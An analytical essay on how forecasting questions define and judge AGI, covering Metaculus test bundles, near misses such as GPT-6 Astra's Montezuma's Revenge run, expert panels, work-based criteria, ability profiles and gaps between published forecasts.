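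Some parts of the Metaculus bundles test whether a system performs consistently. The weakly general question requires the system to pass a Turing test "reliably", and the exams and programming problems average over many items. The model car and Montezuma's Revenge tests depend on the system's best performance, since finishing one car or exploring the game completely once seems to be enough.

### The argument over the models of 2026

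The difference between ceiling and floor explains much of the disagreement about whether AGI has already arrived. *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were "minimum viable AGI", general enough to deserve the name. Its four criteria are that a system can think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a person can do. The post accepts that the fourth is debatable, because the models could not make a sandwich, but attributes this mainly to the software and hardware around them.

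Attempting a task is a much lower bar than succeeding at it. Commenters objected that the models were far better at programming than at most other things, could not keep learning over time, and needed help with any task that would take a person much more than 12 hours. One argued that a system is narrow if it cannot do even one computer task that a typical person can. By that rule, most people would also fail, since nearly everyone is very bad at something that a typical person can do. Others thought that the term "AGI" had become too vague to be worth arguing over.

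The dispute became much more public in September, after Jensen Huang's declaration. Greg Brockman was more tentative about AGI, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Gary Marcus answered that GPT-6 Astra had completed very few of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including the Turing test, intelligence tests, and making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It found strong results on several and no direct evidence on others. These are some of the scores it collected:

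| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 41.4% |

The lower figures aren't necessarily failures, because the percentages don't show how well people would do. A score of 41% could be poor or superhuman, depending on the tasks. For the Turing test, the Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, despite its own warning about crediting one system with another's abilities.

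The best evidence for Astra's generality is still its performance on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, where it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Agent57, DeBERTa and Gato were very different, because each needed training for nearly everything it did well. Astra is general in the sense that it can seriously attempt a very wide range of work on a computer. There is much weaker evidence that it would do nearly all of that work reliably, and hardly any evidence for physical work.

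### Learning from a pass or moving the goalposts

People who doubt that a system is general often reject a test soon after a system passes it. SuperGLUE replaced an easier benchmark, GLUE, after about a year, and the AI Index suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need replacing too. This looks like unfairly changing the standard after it has been met, which is sometimes what happens.

Probability gives one way to tell. Before the test, a sceptic's estimate has to satisfy

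P(general) = P(pass) × P(general | pass) + P(fail) × P(general | fail)

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is general and a 20% chance that it will pass. If a failure would lower their estimate that it is general to 5%, then a pass has to raise it to 30%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Someone who would have counted a failure as evidence against generality cannot say that a pass is no evidence of generality, unless they have learned something else in the meantime.

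A pass usually comes with information about how the system did it, and that information can justify reversing the increase in the sceptic's estimate that the system is general. If the sceptic learns that the developers trained the system for exactly those tests, and such a system would pass as often as a general one, the pass is no longer evidence of generality and the estimate goes back to 10%. The 78 billion frames of training behind Agent57's result on *Skiing* are information of this kind.

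Testers can also discover that a test was too easy. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the first two people to try the hidden puzzles of the original ARC benchmark solved 97% and 98% of them. A test that capable people find this easy cannot distinguish a system at their level from one well below it. That is a good reason to write a harder test, but a high score on the old one still has some value.

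An objection to a test is more convincing when someone raises it before a system passes. Chollet argued in 2019 that practice can produce skill at any known task, a few months before Agent57 proved him right about Atari. Marcus's case is also stronger because he and Brundage published their list almost two years before Astra. Claims that AGI has arrived are likewise more convincing when the criteria come first. *AGI is Here* uses criteria that its author would "probably" have given in 2018 but wrote down only after the models seemed to meet them.

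A good objection should lead to a prediction that a judge can check. A critic who says "It was only trained on exams" implies that the system will do badly at some task that a general system could handle. If the system does well at that task and at the next one the critic suggests, the critic should start to change their mind.

### Checks for a judge to run

A judge who wants to know whether a pass was a false pass needs evidence from outside the bundle. The tests in both Metaculus bundles are short, and their format is public, so the most useful checks are the ones that differ in those respects:

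- Repeat the tests that require only one success, with small changes. A system that builds the car 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of building ten in a row.
- Replace each test with an unfamiliar relative, such as a little-known game instead of Montezuma's Revenge or a piece of flat-pack furniture instead of the car, and allow no extra training.
- Teach the system something new, such as the rules of an invented card game, and ask it to play a week later in a fresh session, without repeating the rules.
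- Give it a job that would take a person several weeks, with instructions that change partway through, such as planning a conference whose venue falls through.
- Ask a few dozen very easy questions, mostly about pictures, and count how often it gets all the variants of a question right.
- Ask the developers how much practice the system had on each test, how many versions they tried, and whether the same weights took every test.

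The judge should choose the new tasks only after the developers have stopped changing the system, and should write down before testing what would count as doing badly. A few ordinary adults should try the same tasks under the same rules. If, for example, they also forget a card game they learned a week earlier, the system's failure to remember it is only weak evidence that the system lacks general intelligence.

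## Judging a near miss: general systems that fail on a technicality

Most ordinary adults would fail the Metaculus bundles too. The weakly general question requires a score at the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, which was about 600 out of 800 in 2016. Nearly all students who take the exam have general intelligence, but at most about a quarter of them could pass the whole bundle, because the other three tests can only reduce the number who pass.

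### People as the control group

We already accept that people are generally intelligent, so if even one such person fails a bundle of tests, passing it cannot be necessary for general intelligence. For most of his career, Stephen Hawking could not have assembled a model car, and in his later years he could write only a few words a minute, so the judges in a two-hour Turing test would have had very little text to go on. A blind mathematician could not read the SAT from images of its pages or play an Atari game from the screen.

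The weakly general question also includes the claim that a typical college-educated person could easily pass its tests. This is hard to defend for the SAT. Graduates do better than test takers as a whole, because many weaker students never finish a degree. Suppose that half of all test takers later graduate, including everyone in the top quarter. Then half of all graduates reached the 75th percentile. Even on those generous assumptions, a typical graduate had about an even chance of passing at 18 and has probably forgotten a lot of algebra since.

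People would not reliably pass some versions of the Turing test. Suppose a judge talks to two participants and has to say which one is human. If both are people, each will be chosen about half the time. A rule that a machine must be chosen 70% of the time would therefore require it to seem more human than a person.

Manifold's copy of the general question contains only the weaker claim that the tests are "all completable by at least some humans".

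Human failures show that a general system could fail the bundle, but they don't show how often a general AI system would. Many people would struggle more with the SAT than with the model car, while an AI system may find the SAT trivial and the model car impossible. To judge a machine's near miss, we have to look at how it failed.

### GPT-6 Astra plays Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 Joey Krug, an investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, published a run in which GPT-6 Astra played Montezuma's Revenge through its third level. The game paused while the model thought. Krug said he was unsure whether the run met the fine print of the weakly general question. The run could not have resolved the question by itself, because the same system also has to pass the other three tests. But it is a good example of a near miss, because whether it meets the Atari condition depends on how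 a moderator reads four parts of the wording.

The system has to *learn* the game. Montezuma's Revenge is famous, so Astra's training data almost certainly included descriptions of it and probably walkthroughs. If Astra was following a remembered walkthrough, the run is weak evidence that it can master an unfamiliar game, which is the ability that matters for generality. An examiner could check by rearranging the rooms and keys and seeing whether Astra adapts or keeps following the old map.

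It also has to use *just visual inputs and standard controls*. Requiring visual inputs tests a real ability. koratkar (2025) had Operator, OpenAI's early computer-use agent, play a simplified version of the first level with little help. Operator could locate text on a screen almost perfectly, but it struggled to see the game, and koratkar attributed most of its problems to poor vision. An agent that received the positions of the player and the enemies as numbers could avoid these problems even if its vision were just as poor.

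凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a similar case, in which an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play through the puzzle game *Portal*. Astra received its character's position as well as screenshots. A similar setup would fail the Atari condition, and rightly, because the software supplied information that Astra would otherwise have had to work out from the images. CozyBlaze also said that the run should not be treated as a standardized benchmark.

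"Standard controls" is more of a technicality. The Atari 2600 had no pause button, so on a strict reading, a player who pauses isn't using standard controls.

Pausing also affects the time limit, which is *the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play*. In the *Portal* run, the game stopped while Astra thought and restarted when it sent a batch of commands. The run took 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, but the edited video is about two hours long. Astra made 3,336 calls to its tools, or one every 26 seconds on average. Few people would survive an Atari game if they moved that rarely while the enemies kept moving.

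The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit refers to time in the game. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, and pausing the game adds none. A pause gives the system more time to think but no more experience of the game, so it doesn't undermine a limit meant to test how quickly the system learns. If the moderator counted real time instead, faster chips could turn a failure into a pass without any change to the model.

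Finally, the system has to *explore all 24 rooms* of the game's first level, which a player can finish without visiting every room. TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge* describes an extreme case, a speedrun that skips most of each temple by using a bug that lets the character climb through the air. Exploration is a real ability, and playing through three levels is good evidence of it, but visiting the last two or three rooms adds very little. A log of the rooms Astra visited would show whether it met the condition. If some were missing, it would be easier to have Astra play on and visit them than to argue about what the author meant.

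### Whether a failure reveals a missing ability

A near miss can still be evidence that a system is general. In the earlier model, a general system passes each test 90% of the time, and a narrow system that nobody trained for the bundle passes 30% of the time. Each pass therefore triples the odds that a system is general. Each failure divides those odds by seven, because the narrow system fails 70% of the time and the general one fails 10% of the time.

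Suppose a system passes three tests and fails one. The likelihood ratio is 3³/7, or about 3.9. If we began with a 10% chance that the system was general, the results should raise it to 30%, even though the system failed the bundle. If the failure had a cause that affects general and narrow systems equally, such as a broken camera, it is not evidence either way, so the ratio is 27 and the probability rises to 75%.

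A judge therefore needs to ask how much more often a narrow system would fail in this way than a general one, which depends on what caused the failure.

Some systems fail a test because their developers trained them not to do what it requires. A machine passes a Turing test by convincing a judge that it is human, but developers usually train commercial chatbots to say that they are AI. Chatbots also refuse dangerous requests. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a chatbot might politely lecture the judge while a person might just say they don't know, and the judge could identify the chatbot from that answer alone.

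*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test the hardest part of the weakly general question because it is the only adversarial one. An adversarial judge can exploit any difference between a machine and a person, so a pass is strong evidence of generality. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the difference the judge found may have nothing to do with intelligence.

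The transcripts can help show whether the machine failed because it lacked an ability. Forgetting what the judges had said an hour earlier would reveal a missing ability, but being recognised by its refusals or typing speed would not. Developers should not get credit just for saying that their model could pass if they let it. They could train a version to play a human character and have it take the test.

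A system can fail a physical requirement because its robot is inadequate or because it cannot control the robot well enough. The general question assumes suitable robot hardware, but a developer's robot may have a clumsy gripper or poor cameras. To tell which reason applies, examiners could ask a person to build the car by operating the same robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras show. If the person fails too, the hardware is probably at fault. If the person succeeds and the AI does not, the AI cannot control the robot well enough. Whether general intelligence requires that ability depends on the definition, but the failure is not a technicality. If no suitable robot exists, the system has not failed the test, because nobody has tested it.

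Limits on speed and format often measure usefulness more than ability. At OpenAI's prices for developers, the *Portal* run would have cost $571, though CozyBlaze's $200-a-month subscription covered it. A system that costs too much today may be cheap next year without learning anything. But speed is sometimes part of the ability. Someone who needs 26 seconds to respond to a child in the road cannot drive, however good the response. A judge can ask how much delay is acceptable in the job that the test represents. A long delay is acceptable for a mathematics problem, but only a short one is acceptable in a conversation.

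Other failures occur because the rule is out of date. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, so no system can now win its silver medal, but the weakly general question requires only a test of the same type. The SAT condition is a bigger problem because it specifies an exam from about 2015 to 2020, and the SAT has since moved from paper to computers. Old papers are the ones most likely to be in a model's training data, but a newly written exam would fall outside the specified dates. A system that did well on the new exam would have given better evidence of its mathematical ability than the condition requires. It might still fail the condition, but we would learn nothing about the system from a failure caused by the exam's date.

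### The letter and the purpose

Suppose a system clearly has the ability a condition was meant to test but fails the condition as written. The moderator can apply the criteria literally and leave the question open, or apply them as intended and resolve it.

Forecasters lose something whether a near miss is judged by a question's exact criteria or by its purpose. Suppose a careful forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a system will satisfy the purpose of a question by its deadline, but only a 30% chance that one will meet the exact criteria. The forecaster answers 30%. Another forecaster has the same view of AI but never reads the criteria, and answers 80%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better.

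| Ruling on a system that satisfies only the purpose | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator follows the letter (no) | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Moderator follows the purpose (yes) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

If the moderator rules by the question's purpose, the person who read the criteria does much worse than the one who didn't. Forecasters who expect this have to predict the moderator as well as the technology. Someone who thinks the two kinds of ruling are equally likely should answer 55%, which is not a good estimate of the probability of either event. Ruling by the exact wording avoids this, but the question may then resolve long after the event most readers care about.

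It is also easy to interpret a question's purpose too broadly. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the weakly general question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, chiefly because of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and Agent57, the Atari-playing agent. But GPT-3 could not play Atari games from the screen and Agent57 could not talk, and the single-system clause was written to exclude such combinations of separate systems. A moderator who accepted this argument would have resolved the question about six years before Krug's run.

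Bettors also disagree about a question's purpose. *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, another play-money market, described its Turing-test criteria as a draft that might change to "better match the spirit of the question". One trader bet because they thought the Turing test was a poor criterion, and assumed that the market would resolve yes only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another might have bet on the draft as written, and no later change could have been fair to both.

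A narrower appeal to a rule's purpose is easier to defend. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued about whether an AI had to exist before the olympiad whose problems it solved. One trader thought a newer model should count as long as it had not seen the questions. That reasonably explains why someone might write "before", since an AI finished before the contest could not have trained on its problems. The trader accepted that a strict reading would keep the market open.

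A moderator has discretion only where a condition's wording is ambiguous. "Equivalent of 100 hours" can mean hours in the game or hours on the clock, and a moderator can fairly choose the reading that fits a test of learning. "All 24 rooms" has only one reading, so if a system has explored only 22, the moderator should rule the condition unmet, even if nobody doubts that the system could find the other two.

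### Writing criteria that allow for near misses

An author can prevent many of these disputes with an equivalence clause, which lets another test replace the named one. The general question includes a simple version, which lets the system assemble the Ferrari model or something equivalent. Such a clause works better if it specifies what has to stay the same. For Montezuma's Revenge, it might allow any game that takes an ordinary adult at least ten hours to explore fully, as long as the system sees only the screen. An equivalence clause would also let a moderator replace a test that has become too well known, such as the old SAT papers. However, developers will look for the easiest equivalent, so somebody has to approve the replacement before the system attempts it.

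The criteria should name the person who will judge a near miss. In the olympiad market, traders expected the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose disagreement had inspired it, to have the final say. One trader thought an unambiguous statement from either of them at some point would be enough. Criteria can make a ruling more dependable by setting a deadline for it and naming a substitute in case the judge dies, loses interest or goes to work for the lab whose system is being judged.

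The person who wrote a criterion is an obvious choice to judge whether it has been met, but may find it hard to decide. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a set of forecasts from that January. Ajeya Cotra, who studies and forecasts AI progress, had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. She had written the forecast only seven months earlier, and a question that stays open for ten years will be harder to judge.

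Authors should also have people take the tests before they publish the criteria. Twenty graduates would have been enough to expose the problem with the SAT. The chance that more than half of a random group of 20 will reach the required score is 0.4% if only a quarter of all graduates can reach it, and 99.7% if 80% can. The volunteers should work under the same rules as the machine, including any pauses, and the author can then set a threshold that most of them reach.

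Another of Cotra's forecasts requires an AI to match an average ten-year-old at *Pokémon*, or at another game of comparable difficulty, without special fine-tuning and with only a generic harness. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps. The forecast doesn't specify whether matching the child means finishing the game or finishing it in a similar number of steps. Counting the steps a few ten-year-olds take to finish it would at least show how much the choice matters.

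Human trials are less helpful for problems that only machines have, such as a trained refusal to pose as a person. Allowing one failure would help in such cases, but it would also let a system pass despite a serious weakness.

Reporting each test separately keeps more information than giving one overall verdict. The AGI Society does this in its comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence. For a forecasting question, each result could be listed as a pass, a fail or untested, with the date, the harness and the reason for any failure. Readers could then see that Astra played through three levels of Montezuma's Revenge with pauses, and decide how much the pauses mattered.

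Forecasters can also predict the parts separately. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, compared with the 100 hours that the weakly general question allows. A system might miss that limit but meet the looser one, and the two results together would show more about how fast it learns than either would alone.

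Separate questions can also cover whether a system meets a question's wording and whether it meets the purpose. Manifold already does this for false passes with a market on whether the general question is too weak, where traders bet on whether the winning system deserves to be called AGI. A companion question for false misses would be whether any earlier system had deserved the name. A named panel could answer it on the day the original question resolves. The moderator of the original could then follow its wording strictly, and the panel's answer would still record whether general intelligence had arrived earlier.

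## Comparing the bundle with other criteria for AGI

A system can pass the bundle without being generally intelligent, or fail it despite being generally intelligent, because the tests only stand in for general intelligence. Forecasters have tried to get closer to the concept by asking someone they trust whether AGI has arrived, comparing AI with professionals at their own jobs, or measuring the abilities behind a system's scores. These criteria avoid some of the bundle's errors, but they are harder to forecast or check.

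### Asking a judge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in AI and other risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes two of the tournament's questions about advanced AI.

One was a bundle of four tests. Forecasters had to say when a "unified AI system" would first be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test reliably, answer questions from many fields with high competency, solve APPS programming problems with high competency, and learn Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. This is roughly Metaculus's general question with the Atari game in place of the model car. The median answer was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

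The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Forecasters gave probabilities for fixed years, so there is no median date. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same years. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, put the superforecasters' 50% chance at about 2070, but a straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in 2077.

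A judge can consider things that aren't on any list. Bostrom could ask how the developers trained the system, notice that it forgets everything overnight, or decide that pausing an Atari game doesn't matter. He should make few false passes or false misses by his own standard of AGI. But forecasters have to predict that standard, which may differ from their own, as well as the technology. A question that runs to 2100 also needs a substitute judge, since Bostrom was born in 1973.

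A panel of judges makes the verdict depend less on one person. If each judge has an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of eleven 99% of the time. Adding judges helps much less when they disagree about what AGI means. If 60% of potential judges have a very strict definition, a larger panel will only make the strict verdict more likely.

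A market on Manifold relied on a monthly poll of the site's users on whether weak AGI existed. The poll gave no definition of AGI, except that a weak system need not handle physical objects. A third of respondents said yes when the market opened, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025. Without a definition, a rising share of yes votes could mean that AI had improved, that people had relaxed their standards, or that different people had voted.

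Panels can also confuse the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. Respondents had to predict what percentage of the panel would describe progress as rapid, but the report treated their answers as the probability of rapid progress.

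Those numbers can be very different. Suppose everyone is sure that progress will be moderately fast and that 40% of the panel will call it rapid. The correct answer to the survey question is 40%, but the chance that a majority will call it rapid is close to zero. The LEAP team corrected the wording in its report and maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings.

### Beating professionals at their own work

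80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the general Metaculus question as too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too lenient because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas. A model could pass its tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. One remedy is to use the ability to do those jobs as the criterion.

LEAP tried this in a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

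- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

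The experts' answers therefore suggest that AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057, rather than in 2050. With a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The 2057 date comes from drawing a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2065, and is only approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

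A false pass is unlikely under this definition, since a system that beat nine out of ten accountants, translators and software engineers at most of their work could hardly be narrow. But it might still fail at the most important tasks, because the 90% rule gives every task equal weight. For example, it might do 90% of a lawyer's tasks very well but be unable to decide whether a client should settle.

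False misses are much more likely. A system that did every desk job as well as an average professional would fail the definition, although most people would probably call it AGI. No human could pass it either. The word "every" means that a system must meet the standard in hundreds of occupations, so the hardest one determines when the definition is met, just as the model car might for Metaculus.

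Checking it properly would be extremely expensive. If there are 300 such occupations and examiners choose 20 tasks from each, paying 20 professionals $500 each per task to establish the human standard would cost $60 million, before any testing of the AI. The 2025 baseline stops the standard from rising as people start to work with AI, but examiners in 2045 would need records of how well people did these tasks in 2025, because many of those workers will have retired and the rest will have changed how they work.

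LEAP avoids the expense by having its panelists vote. The criterion is therefore a detailed description of work that panelists apply by judgement, and each may remember it differently. Even the institute's own post is inconsistent, since a footnote describes the standard as "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is much harder to beat than the 90th percentile.

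One alternative criterion for AGI is the ability to do nearly every task in nearly every desk job. Training a system specifically to meet this criterion is less of a problem than training it to pass a bundle of narrow tests, because a system that met it would be what most forecasters mean by AGI. But if examiners published a sample of the tasks to save money, a developer could train for the sample instead.

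### Measuring what each task demands

Work-based criteria still record only what a system can do on particular tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the abilities behind a system's results to predict how it would perform on tasks it had not attempted.

They first wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands in areas such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people believe. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They then used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

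Next they gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they selected the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, and plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which an S-shaped curve fitted to these rates crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this was 4.3. Repeating the process for each rubric produces a profile of 18 abilities.

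A profile can explain a failure that an average would hide. Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's abilities exceed the demands on three scales and on average, but the system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2.

An ability score also doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the science questions correctly. If examiners added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The score doesn't depend on which other models took the test either, whereas a general factor can change when researchers add new models.

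Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each AI system. It uses a question's 18 demands, and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the chance that the system will answer correctly. On new questions from familiar tasks, it separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used fine-tuned language models or numerical summaries of the text, and its probabilities were considerably more accurate. On new tasks and benchmarks, it predicted results substantially better than the best alternative did.

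This evidence connects performance on some tasks to performance on others, which a bundle doesn't do. But the unfamiliar benchmarks were collections of written questions. The study contained no images, robots or month-long projects, so it doesn't show that a profile would predict whether a system could run an office.

A profile also gives no verdict on AGI until someone chooses a threshold for each ability, which brings back the choice between requiring every ability and allowing some failures. The 50% level is too low for this purpose. Suppose the chance of success on a task with demand *d* is

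1 / (1 + *e*^(1.5(*d* − *a*)))

where *a* is the ability and 1.5 is an invented figure for how steeply success declines. A system with an ability of 4.3 would then succeed 95% of the time only on tasks with a demand of about 2.3 or less. An author who wants reliable performance should set the threshold by the level at which the system nearly always succeeds.

Targeted training is a danger here too, because developers can read the rubrics and train on the public benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues partly account for memorisation by rating how unusual each question is. Examiners can replace old questions with new ones that have the same ratings, without changing what a score means. Rating questions this way would also help with bundles, where a new test has to be as hard as the one it replaces.

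### What the gaps between forecasts show

If two criteria for AGI measured the same thing, the same people should expect a system to meet both at about the same time. Published forecasts for different criteria are decades apart, but they usually differ in other ways too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides another set of forecasts, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation.

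| Criterion | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part bundle | Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 |
| Four-part bundle | Tournament experts | October 2022 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | About 2077 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Tournament experts | October 2022 | About 2056 |
| General Metaculus question | Metaculus users | October 2022 | 2040 |
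| Every task | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree AGI exists | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 2057 |
| General Metaculus question | Metaculus users | June 2026 | 2033 |

*The Bostrom and LEAP dates are straight-line estimates from the published figures.*

Forecasts vary widely depending on who makes them. When the tournament closed, Metaculus users expected a system to pass the weakly general question by 2028 and the general one by 2040. Hadshar judges the tournament's bundle to be harder than the first and easier than the second, so Metaculus users would presumably have chosen a date between those two. Superforecasters chose 2060 for the bundle, at least 20 years later. Some of them probably underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters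 get right and wrong*, which covers 38 resolved tournament questions, finds that participants underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters did so most. MMLU, one of the tests in the general Metaculus question, was among the benchmarks on which models beat their expectations.

Forecasts also depend on when they are made. When Grace and colleagues asked about "every task" in 2022, the forecast was 2060. A year later, with the same definition, it was 2047.

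The gap of about 24 years between LEAP and Metaculus in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about their criteria. The two groups answered within a couple of months of each other, but in 2022 a difference between groups was enough to produce a 20-year gap. Such comparisons can also hide differences in the criteria. 80,000 Hours lists Metaculus, the tournament's superforecasters and a forecasting group called Samotsvety under the same definition. But the tournament's criteria did not include the model car test, and Samotsvety, according to Hadshar, forecast only an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts.

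The two tournament questions seem to provide a fairer comparison, because largely the same people answered both at the same time. Superforecasters put the bundle 38 years away and Bostrom's verdict about 55. However, they gave a date for the bundle and probabilities for Bostrom's verdict, and that difference in format can greatly affect forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about "every task" in both formats, those who gave a date for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34. An effect of that size could account for the whole gap between the bundle and Bostrom's verdict.

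Even when two forecasts share a format and date, a gap between them may not mean that their criteria measure different things. "Every task" and "every occupation" should be almost the same achievement, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although both questions told them to ignore work in which being human is an advantage. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but note that people who got the occupations question had first considered several specific jobs, including surgeon, which may have made full automation seem further away.

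Better evidence comes from a survey that the tournament's participants took after it ended. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour or would transform the world to a similar degree. In the same format, they gave a higher chance, 20.5%, that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Experts' forecasts differed in the same direction, with 25% by 2070 and 45.5% by 2050. So forecasters probably think that an AI could count as AGI well before it could replace all human labour.

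The result is still only moderately strong. The later survey had no rewards for accuracy, and more people answered it. Some answers were also inconsistent. Experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 10% chance by 2100.

It would be more useful than any of these comparisons to ask how likely a panel is to agree, within two years of a system passing the bundle, that the system is AGI. The answer would directly estimate how often a passing system is not AGI, without subtracting one uncertain date from another.

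Manifold's market on whether the general Metaculus question is too weak comes close to this. As a rough guide, its creator will consider whether anything fundamental prevents the winning system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources. If unsure, the creator may poll a few AI safety researchers. Only seven people seem to have traded in the market, so its design is more informative than its 76% figure.

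### When a bundle is the best choice

The criteria have different weaknesses:

| Criterion | Clarity in advance | Cost of checking | Exposure to targeted training | Closeness to what forecasters care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle of tests | High, except for words like "unified" | Low to moderate | High if the tests are famous | Limited, since the tests are short |
| Person or panel | Low | Very low | Low, though labs can lobby the judges | High if the judges share the forecaster's idea of AGI |
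| Real work | Moderate, since people can dispute what counts as a task | Very high without a vote | Low for all work, high for a published sample | High for jobs and the economy |
| Ability profile | Precise scores but no agreed threshold | Moderate, since software does most of the rating | Moderate, since questions are replaceable | Unproven outside written questions |

Someone who cares about a particular consequence of AI should usually forecast that consequence. A government planning for unemployment would learn more from a question about desk jobs than from one about Atari games, even if the answer took longer to check. A company choosing between two models needs to know how each will do on the company's tasks, so a profile of each model's abilities is more useful than a verdict on AGI.

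A bundle is the best choice when strangers have to agree on the verdict, the question may stay open for decades, and nobody has millions of dollars to spend on checking. Most public forecasting questions fit this description. The forecasters on Metaculus's AGI questions could all read the four conditions a system had to meet, though they could not have agreed on a definition of intelligence or on a judge who would still be available in 2050.

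The author can then use the other criteria to correct for what the bundle leaves out. Before publishing, the author could rate the proposed tests with demand scales to see which abilities none of them requires. Zhou and colleagues found that most benchmark questions required no social understanding or spatial reasoning, so a bundle built from popular benchmarks would probably miss both. If a system passes, the panel voting on a separate question about whether it deserves to be called AGI could first give it a few weeks of ordinary office work. Testing one system this way takes much less work than testing every new model.
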